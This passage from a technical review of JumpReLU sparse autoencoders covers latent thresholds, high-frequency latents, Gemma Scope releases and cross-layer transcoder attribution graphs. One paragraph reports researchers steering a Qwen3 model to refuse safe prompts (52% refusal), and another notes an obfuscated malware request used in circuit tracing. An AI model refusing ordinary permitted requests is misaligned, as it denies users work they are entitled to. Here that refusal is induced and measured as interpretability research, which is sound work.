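JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally badly when L0 is too low. At high L0, JumpReLU did better on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with less overlap between latents and clearly better probing scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect this is because each JumpReLU latent has its own threshold. With BatchTopK's single cut-off for all latents, an L0 of 750 may let some latents fire too often while others still fire too rarely. In support of this, JumpReLU's thresholds varied more across latents as L0 rose.

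This is the best sign so far that separate thresholds are useful, since the comparisons in the previous section found almost no benefit at lower L0. However, the JumpReLU SAEs used Anthropic's recipe, whose loss differs from BatchTopK's in other ways, so the thresholds may not be the cause.

### Latents that switch off

Even at a sensible L0, a small change in the input can change which latents fire. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) measured this in *Beyond a Bag of Features* by adding adjectives to nouns. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the latents that fire on "shovel" in "This is a shovel" to keep firing in "This is a yellow shovel", joined by some for "yellow". They built 200 such sequences, each with up to five adjectives, and counted how many of the noun's original latents stopped firing.

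Typically between 20% and 60% did. The share rose with the number of adjectives, and often rose in later layers too. By contrast, in artificial data where activations are sums of fixed directions, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the expected latents when two features appeared together.

The adjective changes the language model's activation at the noun, so a latent that stops firing there may reflect a real change rather than an SAE error. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used the information. Bolik and colleagues doubt that feature absorption is the main cause, because most of their SAEs use Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, yet those SAEs lost latents in much the same way as the others.

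They also examined how far the lost latents were from firing. For a JumpReLU latent with threshold θ, they called a pre-activation "near zero" if it lay between −θ and θ. Of the lost latents that had been active earlier, about 80% were in this range at the noun, and few were strongly negative. So the adjective usually removed support for a latent without producing strong evidence against it. But the range is too broad to show that these latents were just below their thresholds. With θ at 0.5, pre-activations of 0.49 and −0.4 both count as near zero.

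A JumpReLU latent can lose a large output when its pre-activation falls only slightly. If the pre-activation falls from 0.51 to 0.49, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 loses an output of 0.51, while a ReLU latent with its zero point at 0.5 loses only 0.01. A count of lost latents treats these two losses as equal.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* measures such borderline cases directly. On average, a latent's gate pre-activation fell within 0.05 standard deviations of a threshold on 0.02% to 0.06% of tokens. The paper treats this as evidence that latents rarely operate near the boundary. But at an L0 of 64, an average latent in these SAEs fires on only about 0.4% of tokens, so borderline tokens could still equal several percent of the number on which it fires. The typical jump at the boundary was 19% to 66% of the latent's usual strength.

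The adjective experiment cannot show whether JumpReLU is worse than other designs. Bolik and colleagues saw broadly similar trends for JumpReLU, ReLU and TopK SAEs, but the JumpReLU SAEs were trained on Gemma and the others on different language models. TopK also has a built-in disadvantage, because it must drop one latent for every new one it adds. Bolik and colleagues did not thoroughly test Gated or BatchTopK SAEs.

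The noise experiment gives a more direct comparison. Baker and Li ran each token through the same SAE twice with fresh noise, then divided the number of latents active in both passes by the number active in either:

| Initial noise | JumpReLU | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

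Two random sets of 256 latents would score about 0.07. JumpReLU was therefore much more consistent in which latents it activated, though less consistent in how many. In a TopK SAE trained without noise, the gap between the weakest pre-activation kept and the strongest one dropped was typically 0.0001, so even the smallest noise could reorder many latents. Noise in other latents cannot push a JumpReLU latent out in this way. However, part of the difference could come from latents that fire on nearly every token. These turn up in both passes anyway, so an SAE with many of them would score well without being more selective.

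Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds can learn substantially different features. L0 and variance explained varied little across Baker and Li's repeated runs, usually thirteen per setting, but two SAEs could match on both averages and still have entirely different latents. Neither result shows whether learned thresholds make an SAE's features more or less repeatable than TopK does.

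## Latents that fire too often

A JumpReLU SAE can have stable thresholds and the right L0, even when much of that L0 comes from a few latents that fire on almost every token. Researchers usually call a latent high-frequency, or dense, if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Such latents are often hard to interpret, and researchers disagree about whether training should remove them.

### Why an L0 penalty tolerates them

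Let ω_i be the share of tokens on which latent i fires. Averaged over many tokens, the L0 penalty is

λ Σ ω_i

This sum is the same whether one latent fires on 40% of tokens or 400 latents fire on 0.1% each. In the March 2025 update, Smith and colleagues attribute high-frequency latents to this property of the penalty. As long as a latent reduces the squared error by more than λ when it fires, the penalty doesn't push it to fire less often. TopK has the same problem because it also constrains only the total number of active latents.

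An L1 penalty also sums over latents without regard to how often each one fires, but it grows with the strength of each firing. The table compares one strong, frequent latent with 400 weak, rare ones, assuming the latents don't interfere with each other. As in the earlier comparison of the two penalties, λ is 0.04 for L0 and 0.4 for L1, so both cut off features weaker than 0.2. The last four rows are averages per token.

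| | One frequent latent | 400 rare latents |
|---|---|---|
| Each fires on | 40% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens |
| True strength when present | 1 | 0.3 |
| Error removed, L0 training | 0.400 | 0.036 |
| L0 penalty | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Error removed, L1 training | 0.384 | 0.020 |
| L1 penalty | 0.128 | 0.016 |

The frequent latent removes eleven times as much error as the 400 rare ones, but its L0 penalty is no larger than theirs. Its L1 penalty is eight times as large.

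Even so, the frequent latent lowers the total loss under L1, because it reduces reconstruction error by three times as much as it adds to the sparsity penalty. The comparison explains why an L1-trained SAE might have fewer high-frequency latents, but not why it would have none. It also holds only if the frequent latent activates strongly.

Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly. In the comments on *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, a reader asked whether the high-frequency latents came from the JumpReLU or from the L0 penalty. One of the developers guessed that going back to an L1 penalty would remove them, but had not checked. The team had found that L1 gave a worse trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, no better than that of Gated SAEs.

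### How many there are

Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted high-frequency latents in their 2024 comparison on Gemma 2 9B. They ran the SAEs on 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens and recorded how often each latent fired. At the residual-stream sites, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs consistently had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many as TopK SAEs, or fewer. The sparsest SAEs of all three designs had almost none.

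Gated SAEs had about as many latents that fired more than 1% of the time as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more when both reconstructed well at a relatively high L0. Since Gated SAEs had fewer latents that fired more than 10% of the time, the extra latents must fire between 1% and 10% of the time.

High-frequency latents never made up more than 0.06% of an SAE, or about 78 of its 131,072 latents, but they can make up a much larger share of the latents active on a given token. If 78 latents each fire on at least 10% of tokens, an average token activates at least about 8 of them. All these SAEs had an L0 below 100, meaning that an average token activated fewer than 100 latents in total. If the 78 fired on 20% of tokens on average, they would account for about 16 of those active latents, perhaps a fifth of the total.

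Rajamanoharan and colleagues also raise the possibility that JumpReLU's better reconstruction depends on its high-frequency latents. If so, removing these latents would move its frontier back towards that of Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs might already be close to the best that an SAE can do without such latents.

### Penalising frequency

Smith and colleagues tried penalising frequency itself. They replaced the L0 penalty with

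λ Σ ω̂_i (1 + ω̂_i/ω₀)

Here ω̂_i is the fraction of the current batch on which latent i fires, and ω₀ is a frequency chosen in advance. The first part is the ordinary L0 penalty. The second part grows with the square of ω̂_i, so it hardly affects latents whose firing frequency is well below ω₀.

The frequency ω̂_i is an average of step functions, so the original substitute derivative still trains the thresholds. The difference is that a small rise in frequency now costs λ(1 + 2ω̂_i/ω₀) times that rise, instead of just λ times it. For an isolated latent, whose threshold settles at the square root of the cost per firing, ω₀ = 0.1 and λ = 0.04 would give:

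| Firing frequency | Cost per extra firing | Threshold at that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.02λ | 0.20 |
| 1% | 1.2λ | 0.22 |
| 10% | 3λ | 0.35 |
| 40% | 9λ | 0.60 |

The last threshold is an upper limit for a latent that starts out firing 40% of the time. As the threshold rises, the latent fires less often and its penalty falls, so the two balance at a threshold below that limit.

Keeping the linear part of the penalty avoids discouraging rare latents along with frequent ones. Penalising only the square of each frequency would be simpler, but for a given L0 that amounts to minimising the variance of the frequencies, which would discourage both.

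Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty suppressed the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency histogram largely unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary L0 penalty at the same L0, but still compared favourably with Gated and TopK SAEs. This counts against the strong form of the 2024 conjecture, because JumpReLU kept a lead over Gated after losing most of its high-frequency latents. However, the experiment covered only one layer of one model, and some of the lost latents' function may have moved to latents that fire just under 10% of the time.

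The measured effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the scores. Automated interpretability scores are usually averaged with equal weight for every latent, and by this measure Smith and colleagues found no clear pattern, with both JumpReLU versions slightly behind Gated and TopK. But high-frequency latents barely affect this average because there are so few of them. If 78 of 131,072 latents score 0 and the rest score 0.8, the plain average is 0.7995. If those 78 account for a fifth of all firings, weighting each latent by its frequency gives 0.64, which is closer to what someone would find by looking at the latents active on a typical token.

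With frequency weighting, the new penalty tended to beat the ordinary one, although Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Nearly all the SAEs scored lower as L0 rose, but the scores of the frequency-penalised SAEs began to rise again at high L0. Smith and colleagues have no explanation for this.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept their quadratic L0 penalty and added a second penalty on high-frequency latents, but they do not give its formula. With an aggressive setting of the second penalty, no latents in their residual-stream SAEs fired more than 10% of the time, measured on 50,000 sequences. The more frequent of the remaining latents were still slightly harder to interpret. They do not compare these SAEs with otherwise identical ones trained without the second penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty worsens reconstruction.

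### Has the penalty removed the problem or divided it?

Smith and colleagues warn that their penalty may simply split one frequent latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Splitting does reduce the penalty. With ω₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens has a penalty of 0.4 × (1 + 4)λ = 2λ. Four latents that share its direction and divide its tokens equally have a total penalty of 4 × 0.1 × (1 + 1)λ = 0.8λ and produce the same reconstruction. An ordinary L0 penalty is 0.4λ in both cases.

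They add that Gated SAEs may be doing the same thing. That would explain the surplus of Gated latents that fire between 1% and 10% of the time, but the surplus could have other causes.

A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the update that describes the penalty, raised the more basic objection that some directions in a language model may carry information on nearly every token. The latents for these directions would fire often and might look meaningless at a glance. Splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's real features, even if interpretability scores improved. The reader also called the penalty ad hoc, whereas the usual sparsity loss at least relates to the length of a description of the activations. The developers replied that something like this was plausible. They said ad hoc training methods are acceptable as long as the evaluation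 measures the right thing, but the reader doubted that automated interpretability scores do this.

### The case that they are real

The evidence against high-frequency latents is mostly that people and language models struggle to explain them. The pattern is not limited to text. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a high-frequency band in which almost no latent was crisply interpretable, in SAEs on a model that predicts molecular structures. (Its band need not start at 10%.)

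Yet in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequent latents were always the same across several SAEs trained in different ways on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. One fired on about 40% of tokens, increasingly towards the end of the context, and the other on about 35%, increasingly towards the beginning. They also found pairs of frequent latents with almost exactly opposite decoder directions. The less frequent latent in each pair always looked uninterpretable, and they guessed that it existed to cancel mistaken firings of the other, a symptom of imperfect training.

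A 2025 workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, also found such pairs but interpreted them differently. Most high-frequency latents had an opposite partner, and the two never fired together, so they could not cancel each other. If this also holds for GPT-2 small, the guess by Gao and colleagues is wrong.

A simpler explanation is that the two latents represent opposite ends of one quantity, since an ordinary latent cannot represent both. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives this for data along a single line. With a weak L1 penalty, the best solution uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise. With two latents, the decoder's offset moves to the median, and each latent represents departures from it in one direction. Neither latent then needs to fire on more than half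 of all inputs, which matches the observed range of about 10% to 50%.

Dorrell's result concerns ideal activations under an L1 penalty, not a trained JumpReLU encoder. But it implies that going back to L1 would not remove high-frequency latents if the language model has dense quantities to represent. Dorrell also reports, crediting earlier work, that the pairs disappear when latents can be negative.

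In a fuller follow-up, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) paired each latent with the one whose encoder and decoder directions were most nearly opposite to its own, and scored how close the pair came to exact opposites, which would score 1. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The tendency appeared in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

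They then tried to work out what the latents do, mainly in the JumpReLU SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for Gemma 2 2B. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. At layer 25, the model's last, 21 of the high-frequency latents (a fifth of those at that layer) raise or lower the chance that the next token begins with a particular letter. Others at that layer lie along directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one of these directions noticeably changed how uncertain the model was about its next token, but removing several others had hardly any effect.

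One unusual group of latents fires on long stretches of text in the middle layers. A pair of these latents might switch between casino facts and the search for a buyer in one document, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along these directions and used a second language model to judge which side of the pair the resulting text resembled. For the eleven pairs that steered best, the judgment was uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when the judge's examples came from the same document, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. The latents may track the current topic rather than a fixed concept, though an unidentified abstract property could produce similar results. Either way, they would score low on a standard interpretability test, which pools examples from many documents.

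### The retraining experiment

To test whether high-frequency latents are created by SAE training or reflect structure already in the language model's activations, Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They then deleted the subspace spanned by its high-frequency latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of less frequent latents. They did this at SAE widths of 16,384 and 32,768.

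The SAE trained without the high-frequency subspace learned very few new high-frequency latents, while the control still had many. If SAEs needed a few such latents only to reduce leftover error, new ones should have appeared in both. Longer training also did not reduce the number of high-frequency latents. These latents therefore reflect something in the activations, not just an accident of training.

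This does not show that each latent has a meaning. Many rare features could have a small component in the same direction, and the sum of those components would be nonzero on most tokens without representing any one feature. Deleting the subspace would remove that sum just as it would remove a real dense feature. The control is also weaker than it looks, because rarely active latents probably account for much less of the activations' variance than dense ones. A stricter control would delete directions that account for equal variance.

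Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the high-frequency latents, and they accept that some may be noisy mixtures of this kind. The workshop paper also reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same high-frequency subspace but divide it into different latents. Many pairs of axes can describe the same plane, and reconstruction error may not favour any one pair. The subspace could then be real even if most individual latents in it have no clean interpretation, so the two sides of the dispute disagree less than they seem to.

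A better test would train SAEs with and without the frequency penalty at the same L0, then compare how they represent this subspace. If the penalised SAE no longer reconstructs part of it, and deleting that part changes the language model's behaviour, the penalty has discarded information that the model uses. If rarer latents represent it instead, they may have clearer meanings than the latents they replaced, which would favour the mixture explanation, or they may only be fragments of them. Smith and colleagues had not tried their SAEs on steering or probing, which would have been a start. Sun and colleagues found that changing the SAE's width or L0 neither removed the latents along the direction in which layer 12's activations vary most nor produced many more of them. This is some evidence that these latents are not mixtures that a larger SAE would separate, although nobody yet knows what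 they represent.

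## Gemma Scope and cross-layer transcoders

Most people who work with JumpReLU SAEs use collections published by large laboratories, because training SAEs for every layer of a modern language model takes more computing power and storage than most academic groups have. Google DeepMind chose JumpReLU for both of its collections, Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2, and Anthropic chose it for cross-layer transcoders, which model how the activations in one layer lead to those in later layers.

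### Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues published Gemma Scope in 2024 for Google's Gemma 2 models. They chose JumpReLU because it had shown a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, and because it lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, which TopK does not.

Gemma Scope includes SAEs trained at three sites per layer: the combined outputs of the attention heads (before the final linear map that mixes them), the output of the MLP block, and the residual stream after the MLP block.

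| Language model | Widths at every layer and site | Selected layers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16K, 65K | other widths up to 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 16K, 131K | other widths up to 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | none | 131K at layers 10, 22 and 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | none | 16K and 131K at layers 9, 20 and 31 |

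The usual figure of "more than 400" SAEs in Gemma Scope counts two widths at three sites in each of 68 layers, which makes 408. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of these at several levels of sparsity, so the full collection holds over 2,000. The 400 or so in the main count have more than 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap.

The project used over a fifth of the computing power that went into training GPT-3. Eight billion activations from a single site in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project needed about 20 pebibytes of storage. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the language model to regenerate them. The stored activations also let them retrain an SAE with a different λ, which matters because this method requires setting L0 by trial and error.

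JumpReLU is well understood partly because the Gemma Scope SAEs were free to download. Karvonen and colleagues checked their trends on these SAEs, Chanin measured benchmark noise with one of them, and Sun and colleagues studied Gemma Scope's high-frequency latents.

### Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues extended the project in 2025 to five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. This time they covered every layer of every model, including the largest. They kept the same three sites and added several tools that span a whole layer or more:

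| Tool | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | all | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| SAEs | four | 16K, 64K, 256K, 1M | 10, 50, 150 |
| Transcoders | all | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders | four | 16K, 64K, 256K | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | four, jointly | 64K, 256K, 512K, 1M | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders (270M and 1B only) | all, jointly | 256K, 512K | 50, 150 |

The four selected layers lie 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. The million-latent SAEs exist only for the residual stream. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs activations at several layers at once. In this version, each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones.

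All the targets are below 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents overlapped sharply below that level in two other small models. If that result carries over to Gemma 3, the SAEs with a target of 10 are the least trustworthy.

The basic recipe is mostly unchanged, with the same bandwidth, learning rate and starting thresholds, but a quadratic penalty now pushes L0 toward a chosen value and a second penalty discourages high-frequency latents. McDougall and colleagues also used Matryoshka training, but they mention it only when explaining how they built the multi-layer tools. They don't give sizes for the nested groups or compare the method with ordinary training, so the main reason to expect a benefit is that Karvonen and colleagues measured less feature absorption in other Matryoshka SAEs.

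A few of the SAEs and transcoders went through a further stage that takes the language model's predictions into account. Let MSE be the squared reconstruction error, and let KL be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when reconstructions replace the real activations. The loss in this stage is

(MSE + αβ · KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE/KL

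Training treats α as a constant, and β sets how much the predictions matter. The gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of log MSE + β log KL. With β = 1, a 1% cut in the divergence counts as much as a 1% cut in the squared error, whatever their sizes. The same β can therefore be used at many layers and widths.

The instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 have their own SAEs. To train them, McDougall and colleagues used Gemma to generate responses to prompts that people had written for chatbots, then fine-tuned the existing SAEs on the resulting activations. Starting from the existing SAEs made training converge faster, and it lets researchers compare a latent before and after instruction tuning.

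### Qwen3, and the collections that chose TopK

A team from Alibaba and the Beijing Institute of Technology followed Gemma Scope's methods to train SAEs on the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers every layer and all three kinds of site in the 1.7-billion and 4-billion-parameter models, and the residual stream of the first nine layers in the 8-billion-parameter model. The SAEs have 16K or 65K latents and a target L0 of 80 or 160. The team had not yet released the weights when the paper appeared.

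The team chose JumpReLU because earlier work had found it slightly better than Gated and TopK SAEs, it had worked well in Gemma Scope, and it lets the number of active latents vary. They did not compare designs on Qwen3, so their choice shows Gemma Scope's influence but adds no independent evidence that JumpReLU is better.

Thresholded latents are a common choice, but two of the five public collections the paper lists, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope, use TopK instead. This is reasonable, since the two designs perform similarly in most comparisons.

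To show that the SAEs are useful, the Qwen3 team tried to make the model refuse every prompt, harmful or not. They found a latent that fires during refusals and added its decoder direction to the model's residual stream. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts for testing refusals, the 4-billion-parameter model's refusal rate rose from 69% to 95% on unsafe prompts and from 3% to 52% on safe ones. Adding a random latent's direction instead cut refusals of unsafe prompts to about 2%, so the choice of latent mattered. The threshold helped find the latent, but this kind of steering uses only the decoder direction, so a TopK SAE with a similar direction would have steered the model equally well.

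### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one place in a language model, but not how the model computed them. An MLP block computes its output from the residual stream using thousands of neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in their 2024 work on transcoders that an SAE latent is usually a combination of a very large number of these neurons. Tracing how a latent before the block affects one after it means accounting for all of them, and the answer may hold only for the input in question.

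A transcoder replaces the block. Its equations are almost those of an SAE:

f(x) = σ( W_enc x + b_enc )

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here σ is an activation function such as JumpReLU. The training target is different because the transcoder takes x, the input to the MLP block, and is trained to predict y, the block's output, so its reconstruction loss is ‖y − ŷ‖². Each latent then stands for a step of the computation that adds a certain direction to the output if a certain direction is present strongly enough in the input.

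Some of what an MLP block does is close to linear, and a sparse list of latents is a clumsy way to represent a linear map, since such a map acts on every input. McDougall and colleagues therefore trained half of their transcoders with a skip connection, an extra matrix that carries the input straight to the output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The latents can then specialise in what the linear map cannot do.

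### Writing to every later layer

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often needs a separate latent in successive layers, because the model keeps strengthening or carrying along a direction that is already present. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace these with a single latent. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version.

1. A latent belongs to one layer, ℓ. It reads the residual stream there, and the product of its encoder direction with that vector is its pre-activation.
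2. A JumpReLU with the latent's own threshold turns the pre-activation into an activation.
3. If the latent fires, it adds its activation times a decoder vector to the predicted output of the MLP block in layer ℓ. It also adds its activation times a different decoder vector to the prediction for layer ℓ+1, another for layer ℓ+2, and so on to the last layer.

The prediction for any one block is therefore a sum over all the latents in that layer and the layers before it:

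ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

where a^{ℓ′} is the list of activations in layer ℓ′, and W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} holds the decoder vectors with which those latents write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the errors of all the layers together, plus a sparsity penalty:

L = Σ_ℓ ‖y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh( c ‖d_i^ℓ‖ a_i^ℓ )

This is the tanh penalty from Anthropic's SAE recipe, except that d_i^ℓ is now all of a latent's decoder vectors concatenated. If a latent writes a vector of length 0.6 to one layer and a vector of length 0.8 to another, the concatenated vector has length 1.

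Because tanh levels off, a strongly active latent adds about λ to the loss, however many layers it writes to. Two such latents in separate layers add about 2λ. The loss is therefore lower with one latent that writes to many layers, if it reconstructs the activations equally well.

### How well a CLT can stand in for the model

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They found that JumpReLU with the tanh penalty gave modestly better reconstruction at a given L0 than the alternatives they tried, though they suspect other combinations could do about as well.

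| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Range of sizes (latents) | 300,000 to 10 million | 300,000 to 30 million |
| L0 of the largest CLT | 88 | 235 |
| Normalised reconstruction error of the largest | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens for the largest | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

L0 here counts active latents across all layers. In the 18-layer model, whose first layer has no MLP block, this averages only about five per layer.

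A stricter test runs the language model with its MLP blocks replaced by the CLT's predictions. Errors in early layers then feed into later ones, and the CLT receives activations unlike those in its training data. With the largest CLT, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement on all text would presumably be higher, because much of it is easy to predict.

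CLTs matched the model's output more often than single-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents. That comparison favors CLTs, because each of their latents has many more decoder weights and takes more compute to train. With equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and equally well on others.

### Splitting an activation into its sources

A CLT is meant to show which latents caused which others on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues draw the result as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node contributed to the next.

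These contributions add up exactly only if everything between two latents is linear. A transformer's MLP blocks are nonlinear, but the CLT replaces them. Attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, also depend nonlinearly on the activations, and normalisation divides each vector by its own size. Ameisen and colleagues therefore record the attention patterns and divisors the model used on the prompt and hold them fixed. They also add each layer's reconstruction error back in as an extra node, so the final output matches the model's exactly.

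With all this in place, the contribution of a source latent s to a later latent t is

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation. The weight w_{s→t} combines the vectors that s writes, the fixed attention and residual paths that carry them, and the encoder direction of t. The contributions from all sources add up to the pre-activation of t. The sum would mean little if the activation function then distorted it, but above the threshold a JumpReLU passes the pre-activation on unchanged.

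Take a latent with a threshold of 1.5 and four sources:

| Source | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 2.0 × 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Latent B | 3.0 × 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Token embedding | | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction error | | −0.2 |
| Total | | 2.2 |

The total exceeds the threshold, so the latent fires at 2.2, and latent A accounts for 1.2 of that.

This exact split also works for a TopK latent, and for a ReLU latent above zero, because both pass on their pre-activation unchanged. But a ReLU latent would need a bias of −1.5 to start firing at the same point as the JumpReLU latent. Its activation would then be 0.7, and the bias would be the largest entry in the table. JumpReLU keeps the cut-off out of the sum for the same reason that it keeps it out of the estimate of a feature's strength.

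### Attribution through the jump

The split describes how strong an active latent is, but not why it fired. In the example, latent B contributes 0.9 to the total. Without it, the total would be 1.3, which is below the threshold, so the output would fall from 2.2 to zero. Removing latent A would have the same effect, so the two removals together appear to account for 4.4, twice the actual output.

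Integrated gradients leaves out the jump, as an earlier section showed. If all four sources grow from zero together, it gives a change of 0.7 instead of 2.2. The missing 1.5 is the latent's threshold, and the same kind of error occurs each time a latent switches on along the path.

Latent A supplies 1.2/2.2 of the movement along the path, so it should get that share of both the jump and the 0.7, which brings it back to 1.2. This repair is harder in a whole network, where many latents switch on and off at different points along the path and each jump changes what later latents receive. Ameisen and colleagues avoid the problem by taking the set of active latents as given and computing contributions only at the actual input. This makes their graphs exact but leaves unexplained why each latent is above or below its threshold.

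The omission matters most for inactive latents. Suppose that on another prompt the same latent receives 2.4 from its positive inputs and −1.1 from a latent that suppresses it. The total of 1.3 is below its threshold, so the latent outputs zero. By default, the graph leaves out both the latent and the suppression that kept it inactive.

Ameisen and colleagues give a real example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which some latents represent being unable to answer and latents for well-known people or things suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer therefore requires explaining why the "can't answer" latents were inactive. The researchers found these latents using pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an unknown "Michael Batkin", and focused on latents active in at least one prompt from each pair.

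Without such a pair of prompts, there are tens of millions of silent latents to choose from. One of their proposals is to look for latents that are a single deletion away from firing. The linear split also applies to pre-activations below the threshold, so a first version of this search is easy for any one latent. In the example above, deleting the contribution of −1.1 would raise the total to 2.4 and switch the latent on.

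### Other gaps in the graphs

Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graphs can't explain why the model attends to particular words. Given a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that breaks off at a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not why the model attended to it. Similarly, for multiple-choice questions, the graph shows the model copying the letter of the right option, but not how it recognised that option as right. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

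Reconstruction errors can also outnumber the latents. In a prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and letters, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. These nodes feed into later latents, but nobody can trace what caused them.

A CLT may also reproduce the language model's activations through different steps than the model uses. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", single-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen latents in successive layers. The CLT replaced the chain with latents in the first layer that write to all the later ones. This makes the graph much easier to read, and little is lost if the later layers only amplify the concept. But the single-layer transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other, which the CLT's graph doesn't show. If the language model works this way,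 the CLT has left out part of the mechanism.

The loss function favors such shortcuts because it penalizes squared reconstruction error and active latents, but not skipped intermediate steps. Suppose layer 1 detects something and layer 2 computes a consequence that always follows from it. Single-layer transcoders need two active latents to represent this, while a CLT needs only one, because the first latent can write the consequence directly. This halves L0 and leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

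Ameisen and colleagues therefore checked the graphs by intervening on the real model. When they switched off one latent and measured the effect on another, the graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. They also perturbed the real model and the replacement model in the same way. The two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are thus a good source of hypotheses, but those hypotheses still need to be tested on the real model.

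### Cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 3

The main practical obstacle to CLTs is the number of decoder weights. A 26-layer model needs 26 decoder matrices if each layer has its own transcoder. In a CLT, the first layer's latents write to 26 layers, the second layer's to 25, and so on, which makes 351 matrices of the same size. A 62-layer model would need 1,953. The number of matrices grows with the square of the number of layers, which is presumably why McDougall and colleagues trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

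They used sparse kernels, code that skips the decoder weights of inactive latents, so that the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The weights still have to be stored, so they spread the storage over many processors. Ameisen and colleagues point out that JumpReLU is slightly harder to combine with sparse kernels, because its straight-through estimator also sends gradients to latents just below their thresholds, which the kernels would otherwise skip. DeepMind's recipe sends these gradients only within a narrow window around each threshold, which should keep the number of such latents small.

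McDougall and colleagues saved more time by not starting from random weights. They first tried joining single-layer models, taking the first latents from each layer because Matryoshka training had put the broadest ones there. Neighbouring layers often supplied latents for the same concept, so they worked through the layers in order and, each time they picked a latent, removed the most similar latents from later layers. They measured similarity by the product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later one's encoder direction.

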